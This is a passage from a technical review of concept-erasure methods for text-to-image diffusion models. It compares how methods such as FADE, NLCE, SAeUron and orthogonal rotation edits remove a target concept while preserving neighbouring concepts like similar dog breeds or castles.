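The rank correlation over the ten targets is −0.83. It is still −0.77 when SalUn is excluded because some of its figures for the added targets contradict each other. A correlation this strong would rarely occur by chance, and it is better evidence for the role of overlap than the theorem is.

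The effect is modest, however. Among the added targets, NP falls only from 65.0 to 58.8 as $\hat\kappa$ more than doubles, and the correlations for single methods range from −0.2 to −0.7. Part of the effect may be hidden because the methods removed some targets less completely than others. ESD reached a UA of 97.9 on snakes but only 60.5 on cars, and EraseDiff reached 88.1 on snakes and 47.4 on cars. Training until cars were removed as completely as snakes would probably have done more damage to vans and sedans.

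High overlap seems to make a clean edit harder. Wang and colleagues report results for individual targets with up to seven methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, only three of these results have both a UA above 90 and an NP above 80, and all three are for castles or snakes, the two targets with the least overlap. On castles, AdvUnlearn reached a UA of 100 and an NP of 83.1, while SEOT, which adjusts the encoded prompt as the model generates a picture, reached 98.0 and 98.2. On snakes, ESD reached 97.9 and 81.3.

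AdvUnlearn's castle edit is the most convincing of the three. SEOT still produced a castle for 6.5 percent of the prompts that only hint at one, down from 9.5 percent before the edit, so it mostly blocked the word. The snake result is weak evidence of a clean edit, because all seven neighbours are snakes, such as cobra, python and rattlesnake.

Castle's low overlap also depends on the denoising step. At step 10, its $\hat\kappa$ is 0.77, the same as cat's at step 25. The theorem is supposed to apply at any step where its assumptions hold, so castle should be about as hard to remove cleanly as cat. The value at step 25 may help predict the damage without being its cause.

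At least one edit has worked well on a target that probably has high overlap. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) removed German Shepherds from a fast image generator so completely that a classifier recognised none. The classifier still recognised five other breeds, including the very similar Malinois, in an average of 77.8 percent of their pictures. Accuracy before the edit can't have been above 100 percent, so NP is at least 77.8. The test covers only one breed and has no estimate of $\hat\kappa$, but it suggests that closely related concepts don't have to be damaged as badly as they were with SalUn.

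### SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test on two newer models, using ESD for three targets.

| Target | SD 1.4: κ̂ | UA | NP | SDXL: κ̂ | UA | NP | FLUX: UA | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.77 | 66 | 87.4 | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 | 83 | 37.8 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 88 | 83.0 | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 | 85 | 40.5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 75 | 93.5 | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 | 78 | 35.6 |

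On SDXL, NP falls as $\hat\kappa$ rises, as predicted. Uneven removal can't explain this, since dog had the lowest NP even though ESD removed it least. But three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

The SDXL results also weaken the idea that high overlap rules out a clean edit. Edits targeting cat and castle, with overlaps of 0.65 and 0.72, both reached a UA above 90 and an NP above 80. No reported edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached both scores for a target with an overlap of 0.52 or more. Castle's overlap is far higher on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet ESD preserved its neighbours slightly better on SDXL. The training settings differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a given value of $\hat\kappa$ doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

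FLUX has no cross-attention layer like the one in the older models, so overlap had to be measured another way. The substitute measure was close to 1 for every target, but also for airplanes and teapots, so it can't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. The damage was still clear, with NP falling to between 35.6 and 40.5 while CP stayed above 95. ESD harmed the neighbours of castle almost as badly as those of dog.

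This damage probably doesn't start in the text encoder. In T5, the text encoder FLUX uses, the same estimate gave an overlap of exactly 0 for all five original targets at every layer tested. In CLIP's text encoder, as used by SDXL, nine out of ten concepts had an overlap of 1. If these estimates are right, an image generator can receive well-separated descriptions of dogs and puppies and still lose both concepts. The edit itself might also cause some of the damage, since ESD changed about a billion weights in FLUX.

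### Overlap depends on how the model was trained

None of these tests varies overlap alone. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, came closer with image classifiers. They chose sets of 3,000 training pictures to forget. In the model's representation, some sets were well separated from the remaining pictures and others were thoroughly mixed with them. Every method did worse on the mixed sets, and SalUn and plain random labelling did very badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when these methods force a wrong label onto one picture, similar pictures that the model should keep take on the wrong label too. If so, the problem is in the training objective, and a better mask might not fix it. But the sets contained different pictures, so some sets may have been harder to forget for reasons other than overlap.

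In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. Articles on biology could update only a small reserved part of the network for a share of the training steps, which ranged from none to all across the six models. The larger this share, the more clearly the model separated biology from other subjects.

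They then made all six models unlearn biology and compared them at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the three methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with ordinary training. Under the third, the loss was about 1.3 times smaller, which is within the margin of error. The related subjects in this experiment were medicine, chemistry and earth science, and no method trained on them to protect them. With a form of gradient ascent, the damage to these subjects was again about four times smaller in the well-separated models. The second method showed a slight benefit, and the third showed no clear pattern.

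This is the best evidence that overlap causes spillover, though it comes from language models, and the special training may also have changed other things, such as how many units carry biology. Removing the same knowledge of biology did more or less damage depending on how the model had learned it, so the damage isn't a fixed property of the concepts.

Image generators may work the same way. *Pristine Models* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated dogs during the original training instead of removing them afterwards. On the concepts to be kept, the resulting model scored 0.63 for how well pictures matched their prompts and had an FID of 8.35, compared with 0.31 and 12.43 for a conventionally trained model after UCE had removed dogs. However, isolation has to be planned before training, so it doesn't help with a concept that becomes unwanted later or a model already in use.

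## Ways to make the edit more selective

If removing the concept of horses from a trained model also damages its concept of donkeys, recomputing the mask is one option. Others are to specify related concepts to protect, edit learned features instead of neurons, or restrict the form of the edit. Papers on all three of these approaches report a better balance between removal and preservation than older methods achieve, but only a few test the concepts most at risk of damage.

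### Protecting the closest neighbours

TRuST's preservation loss covers everyday concepts, most of which the edit is unlikely to damage. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduces FADE, a method that protects the concepts closest to the target. The unedited model generates images of every candidate concept, a recognition network turns each image into a vector, and FADE averages the vectors for each concept. It then protects the five concepts whose average vectors are closest in direction to the target's.

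FADE then keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them, using three losses. The adjacency loss penalises any difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for the neighbours. The guidance loss pulls the prediction for the target towards the original model's prediction for a neutral "null" concept. The erasing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{er}} = \max\left(0,\ \overline{\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(u) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(a) \rVert^2} - \overline{\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(u) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(u) \rVert^2} + \delta\right)$$

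where $u$ is the target, $a$ a neighbour, $\delta$ a margin, and the bars stand for averages over samples. The loss reaches zero once the new prediction for the target is closer to the neighbours' old predictions than to its own old prediction, by at least the margin. Thakral and colleagues describe this as keeping the target and its neighbours apart, but the formula pulls the target towards them. A prompt for the removed breed may therefore produce a similar breed, which a breed classifier would count as successful removal.

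In the main test, Thakral and colleagues removed individual dog breeds, flower species and bird species from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Classifiers trained to tell these apart then labelled the generated pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which the target was gone, followed by the share of pictures of neighbouring concepts that the classifiers recognised. The SPM method trains small add-on adapters.

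| Method | Welsh springer spaniel | German shepherd | Pomeranian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 / 20.0 | 100 / 20.0 | 100 / 34.0 |
| UCE | 98.2 / 41.8 | 100 / 46.2 | 100 / 50.7 |
| SPM | 57.8 / 65.1 | 99.2 / 70.8 | 33.6 / 95.2 |
| FADE | 99.6 / 92.6 | 100 / 95.5 | 99.8 / 94.8 |

FADE also scored about 90 percent or more on both measures for all three flowers and all three birds. Thakral and colleagues combine the two measures into the Erasing-Retention Balance score (ERB), which is their harmonic mean. ERB is low if either measure is low, so ESD gets 33 for the Welsh springer, while an ordinary average would give 60.

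These are the best results for close neighbours in the tests discussed here, but the comparison favours FADE. The test uses the same five neighbours that the adjacency loss protects. The other methods ran with their standard settings, although UCE's formula can also take a list of concepts to keep. The table therefore shows that FADE can protect breeds it trains on, but gives little evidence that it protects others. Thakral and colleagues also report good results with ten neighbours per target, but these would show whether the protection extends to untrained neighbours only if the training left out some of the ten.

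FADE's experiment with the separate losses suggests that specifying which neighbours to protect is not enough. Without the guidance loss, FADE still removed the Welsh springer completely, but neighbour accuracy fell from 92.6 to 76.1 percent even though the adjacency loss still protected the same five breeds, so what the target turns into apparently matters a great deal. Without the adjacency loss, neighbour accuracy fell to 80.2 percent, and removal fell from 99.6 to 25.4 percent. The drop in removal is odd, because a term that only protects the neighbours should make removal harder. The balance between the losses may have worked only when all of them were used.

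Forty participants looked at real examples, then judged pictures of the nine targets and their three closest neighbours. FADE had the highest ERB based on their judgments, but it was only 59.5, compared with 94.6 to 98.6 based on classifiers. Some of the gap may come from people's difficulty in telling breeds apart. Forget-Me-Not, which ruined nearly all the neighbours according to the classifiers, still scored 43.1 with the participants.

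### Protecting neighbours without training

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, protect neighbours without any fine-tuning. Their method, NLCE, searches a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, for those closest in meaning to the target. It discards abstract or obscure terms and ranks the rest by their visual similarity to the target according to CLIP. It then changes how cross-attention reads each word vector $y$:

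$$y' = y - \beta P_u y + \gamma P_n P_u y$$

$P_u$ extracts the part of the vector that lies along the target's directions, and $P_n$ does the same for the neighbours' directions. The method subtracts the target part and restores the portion that the neighbours share. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how much it subtracts and restores.

A simplified two-dimensional example shows what this does. Let "horse" be the vector (1, 0) and "donkey" (0.8, 0.6), with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both 1. Subtracting the horse part leaves donkey at (0, 0.6), whose cosine similarity with the original donkey vector is 0.6. Putting back the shared part gives (0.51, 0.98) and raises the similarity to 0.90. But the same step turns "horse" into (0.64, 0.48), which points in the same direction as "donkey". As with FADE's erasing loss, the protection works partly by replacing the target with a neighbour.

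NLCE runs the U-Net twice at every denoising step in case traces of the target remain. The first pass locates the parts of the picture that still attend to the target. The second pass reduces that attention and sets the features there to zero if the signal is strong enough.

Shi and colleagues also removed single dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they measured how well the model preserved all the remaining breeds, not just the nearest ones. RECE is a variant of UCE that also searches for ways to bring the target back. GLoCE is an earlier method that edits only the part of the picture showing the target.

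| Method | Chesapeake Bay retriever still recognised | Other breeds recognised | Bluetick still recognised | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 49.1% | 0% | 56.7% |
| RECE | 0% | 61.5% | 0% | 73.3% |
| GLoCE | 84% | 74.5% | 28% | 73.6% |
| NLCE | 16% | 79.1% | 0% | 75.9% |

NLCE kept the most breeds recognisable in both cases. It led RECE by less than three points on the Bluetick hound and by more on the retriever, but it left the retriever in 16 percent of the pictures, while RECE left it in none. The rates for the targets are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that each is based on 25 pictures, so 16 percent would be four pictures. The paper's averages over all breeds could also hide greater damage to the breeds closest to the target.

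When NLCE removed ten breeds at once, it preserved the others better than when it removed one. The other breeds were recognisable in 91.9 percent of pictures, compared with 10.2 percent for UCE. The likely reason is that, with several targets, NLCE applies the edit for a breed only if the prompt mentions that breed or something close to it, so the model is nearly unedited for most prompts about other breeds. However, removal was weaker, and the targets were still recognisable in 26.8 percent of their pictures.

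The two passes roughly double the U-Net's computation for each picture. Removing ten concepts took 530 seconds, including preparation and image generation, compared with 6,951 seconds for SPM. As with SNCE, users of an open model can leave the method out.

### Editing features instead of neurons

FADE and NLCE choose which concepts to protect, but the model may still represent the target and its neighbours with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which SNCE applies to the text encoder, can also supply features of the U-Net to edit. Such an autoencoder usually takes the vector $x$ that one block adds to the image features at one location, and computes

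$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_1) + b_2\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_1$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature can therefore combine many neurons, including neurons that contribute to other features. If horses and donkeys activate the same neurons in different combinations, the autoencoder may give them separate features. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whatever those features mean.

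SAeUron, a method by Cywiński and Deja, finds features that are more active for the target than for other content and suppresses them while the model generates a picture, without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues tested it by setting a single feature to zero for each target. The last column shows how often prompts that only hint at the target still produced it, with the rate before the edit in brackets.

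| Target | UA | NP | CP | Target from indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 72.0 | 85.6 | 96.0 | 37.5 (96.0) |
| Horse | 78.0 | 82.5 | 94.0 | 39.5 (75.5) |
| Bear | 85.5 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 15.0 (85.5) |
| Dog | 78.0 | 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.5 (27.0) |

For horse, SAeUron kept more than twice as much neighbour accuracy as SalUn, though it removed fewer horses. For dog, SAeUron destroyed almost all of the neighbour concepts in the test. The estimated overlap κ̂ is only slightly higher for dog than for horse, and ESD preserved dog's neighbours well, so overlap alone can't explain the result.

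One plausible explanation is that the feature represents dogs in general. The test's neighbours of "dog" are all dogs, so such a feature would remove them too, and in that sense the edit worked as intended. A feature for domestic cats could spare the tigers and other wild species among the neighbours of "cat". But this can't fully explain the result, because the edit also damaged the unrelated controls and still left a dog in 22 percent of the pictures from prompts that named one. Like a neuron, a feature can evidently be too broad in some ways and incomplete in others.

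The autoencoder may also have no suitable feature. SAeUron's published features don't include one for castles, and when Wang and colleagues used its architecture feature instead, the model still drew castles. Running the autoencoder also slows the generation of every picture. *Concept Acupuncturist* measured a 73 percent increase in generation time on SDXL-Turbo. At the paper's assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the extra time adds about $560 per million pictures.

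### Training a block to imitate the feature edit

*Concept Acupuncturist* avoids this running cost by using the autoencoder only during training. It starts with ready-made autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo and scores each feature by

$$s_f = \frac{\mu_f(\text{target})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{target})} - \frac{\mu_f(\text{other})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{other})}$$

where $\mu_f$ is the feature's average activation on the given prompts. A high score means that the feature accounts for a larger share of the block's activity when the target is present. The method selects the block with the highest-scoring feature, along with every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high.

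It then multiplies the strongest feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the target, and the others by proportionally smaller amounts. The autoencoder converts the altered features back into an output for the block. Fine-tuning trains the block to produce this output for target prompts and its original output for other prompts. Because the method records the block's inputs and outputs in advance, training doesn't have to generate pictures and takes about 11 minutes instead of 21. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder, so users can't switch the edit off.

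With one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo, this method removed nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes in 80 percent of pictures on average, compared with 44 percent for SAeUron. Its average FID was slightly worse, at 29.8 against 27.9. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both methods removed the targets more than 95 percent of the time, but this method's FID was 82 and SAeUron's was 267, which means SAeUron's pictures had very little in common with the originals.

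None of these scores measures the effect on closely related concepts. The closest evidence is that removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture. Churches were also harder to isolate. Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" didn't remove the church. An edit that has to suppress more features is more likely to suppress some that also help generate cathedrals or castles.

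The scoring formula offers a simple way to look for features specific to the target concept. To remove horses, one could use donkeys and zebras as the "other" prompts. A feature equally important for horses and donkeys would then score close to zero and stay out of the edit. The same prompts could also be used in the preservation part of the training. The paper uses general prompts without the target, so it doesn't test this.

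### Keeping the angles between neurons

Another approach restricts how an edit can change the weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, rotate whole weight matrices instead of adding corrections to them. They define a neuron as a column of the matrix that produces keys or values in cross-attention. In a small experiment with cats, halving the length of every neuron hardly changed the pictures. Rotating all the neurons together changed what the model drew, while rotating each one separately ruined the picture. They conclude that the neurons' directions encode the concept, and that the angles between neurons have to stay the same for the model to draw well.

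The method therefore looks for a rotation $P$ that solves

$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\ \lVert PWC_u - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert PWC_0 - WC_0 \rVert^2$$

$C_u$ contains the word vectors of the targets, $C_*$ those of their replacements, and $C_0$ those of concepts to keep, including neighbours chosen for the task. The first term moves each target to its replacement, and the second keeps the concepts in $C_0$ unchanged. A standard matrix formula gives the solution without training. For several targets at once, Sun and colleagues replace the first term with a looser one that acts on the targets as a group.

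Restricting the edit to a rotation has a drawback for close neighbours. A rotation preserves all angles, so if it moves the key for "horse" but not the key for "donkey", the angle between them can't change. The replacement for "horse" must therefore be exactly as close to "donkey" as "horse" was. A general word such as "animal" may come near this, but "church" will not. With a poor replacement, the formula has to either leave part of the "horse" key in place or move the "donkey" key. An added correction doesn't have this limit because it doesn't have to preserve angles.

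Sun and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, the removed class was still recognisable in 4.6 percent of pictures, and the other nine classes were recognisable in 98.7 percent, the same as before. After the removal of cats, the other nine classes averaged 98.71 percent, so dogs, the class closest to cats, must have been recognisable at least 88 percent of the time, even if the remaining eight had perfect scores.

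But telling a dog from a cat or a truck is easy. UCE also kept 98 percent of the other classes in the cat test, but only 42 to 51 percent of neighbouring dog breeds in Thakral and colleagues' test. The rotation could have the same weakness, although it did well on a larger task, removing 100 celebrities. The targets remained recognisable in 3.4 percent of pictures, while recognition of 100 other celebrities fell only from 97.5 to 94.4 percent. The edit took 4.3 seconds, so it takes little time to try the method and run a proper neighbour test on the result. Sun and colleagues warn that a prompt for the target may produce something between two meanings instead of the intended replacement.

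### Redirecting the text encoder

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edit the text encoder and leave the U-Net unchanged. They train only the encoder's first block, but set the training target for the output of its last block, which represents the prompt's full meaning. The target for "Van Gogh" is either the vectors for a broader term such as "painting" or a random direction. When they instead used random directions as targets for the first block's output, to remove nudity, the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187, probably because many concepts share the features at that stage.

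On UnlearnCanvas, the version with broader terms removed objects 96.2 percent of the time and kept other objects recognisable in 97.8 percent of pictures. SalUn scored lower on both measures, especially removal. Few of the benchmark's objects are closely related, so the result doesn't show how well the method would preserve donkeys. However, the method uses only 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19.9 for SalUn, and needs no pictures of concepts to keep.

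Every prompt passes through the edited encoder, so the edit can also harm concepts it wasn't meant to change. When Lee and colleagues combined an encoder edited to remove nudity with a U-Net edited to remove 50 celebrities, recognition of the celebrities to be kept fell from 88.5 to 79.3 percent. They also note that the method redirects every word in a target prompt equally, which may suppress information unrelated to the target.

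*Forgetting is Competition* (2026) borrows the idea of retroactive interference from the psychology of memory, in which new memories make older ones harder to reach by competing for the same pathways. Its method, SurgUn, changes selected weights to create such competition for the target concept alone. The paper applies it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SANA, a diffusion transformer. If the theory carries over, this competition would most affect neighbours that share the target's pathways, so SurgUn needs testing on close neighbours as much as any other method.

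### Removing one dog breed

Suppose an engineer wants to remove the Welsh springer spaniel from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and keep all other breeds. The engineer should first check whether success can be measured, by generating 100 pictures each of the target and its ten closest breeds with the unedited model and labeling them with a classifier trained on dog breeds. The general classifier of Wang and colleagues wouldn't work because it has labels for only four breeds. If the breed classifier often confuses the Welsh springer with, say, the Brittany, the engineer should stop and find out whether the classifier can't tell them apart or the model draws them alike. In either case, scores after an edit would mean little.

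FADE is a sensible first choice because Thakral and colleagues tested it on this breed. The engineer could protect five of the ten breeds and keep the other five for testing, with some very similar breeds in each group. If recognition of a breed falls from 90 to 80 percent, measured on 100 pictures before the edit and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a single breed gives only a rough estimate. The average over five breeds has a standard error of about 2 points.

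If the held-back breeds lose more than about 10 points but the protected ones don't, the protection isn't extending to breeds outside the protected list. The engineer should then protect more breeds and hold back new ones for the next test. If even the protected breeds lose that much, a longer list is unlikely to help, and the engineer should weaken the edit or try another method. The orthogonal edit is worth trying because it takes only seconds.

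Feature editing should come later, and only after the engineer has checked the features. Before training anything, the engineer can run pictures of the Welsh springer and other spaniels through the autoencoder. If the best feature for the Welsh springer is about as active for the other spaniels, suppressing it will probably repeat SAeUron's failure with dogs.

The engineer also has to look at what the prompt "Welsh springer spaniel" now produces. If it produces a Brittany, the edit will pass the classifier's test. That may be acceptable for a dog breed, but it might not be if the target were a real person and the edit substituted a lookalike.

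### Removing castles

Castle's low overlap suggests that explicit protection may be unnecessary, although the estimate varies with the denoising step. Measurement is harder here than with dogs, because Wang and colleagues' classifier missed many of castle's neighbours even before any edit. The engineer should therefore look at the unedited model's pictures of fortresses, keeps, palaces and cathedrals, and decide which count as castles. If most "fortress" pictures show what anyone would call a castle, fortress belongs with the target, and the edit should change those pictures. Palaces and cathedrals are better tests of unwanted damage.

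The choice of method depends on who controls the model. On a hosted service, where users can't remove safeguards, SEOT is a good start because it left castle's neighbours almost untouched, and few prompts that only hint at a castle produced one in the first place. If others will download the model, the edit has to be in the weights, and AdvUnlearn is the better candidate. It preserved most of the neighbours and left a castle in only 1 percent of the pictures from indirect prompts. Wang and colleagues say such fine-tuning takes about one GPU-hour per target.

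If the number of recognisable pictures of palaces or cathedrals falls by more than a fifth, the engineer can add a loss that explicitly names them as concepts to preserve, as FADE does, and train again to the same level of castle removal. If the damage doesn't shrink, the remaining options are to stop the edit earlier and accept that the model will still draw some castles, or to leave the weights unedited and filter the output.
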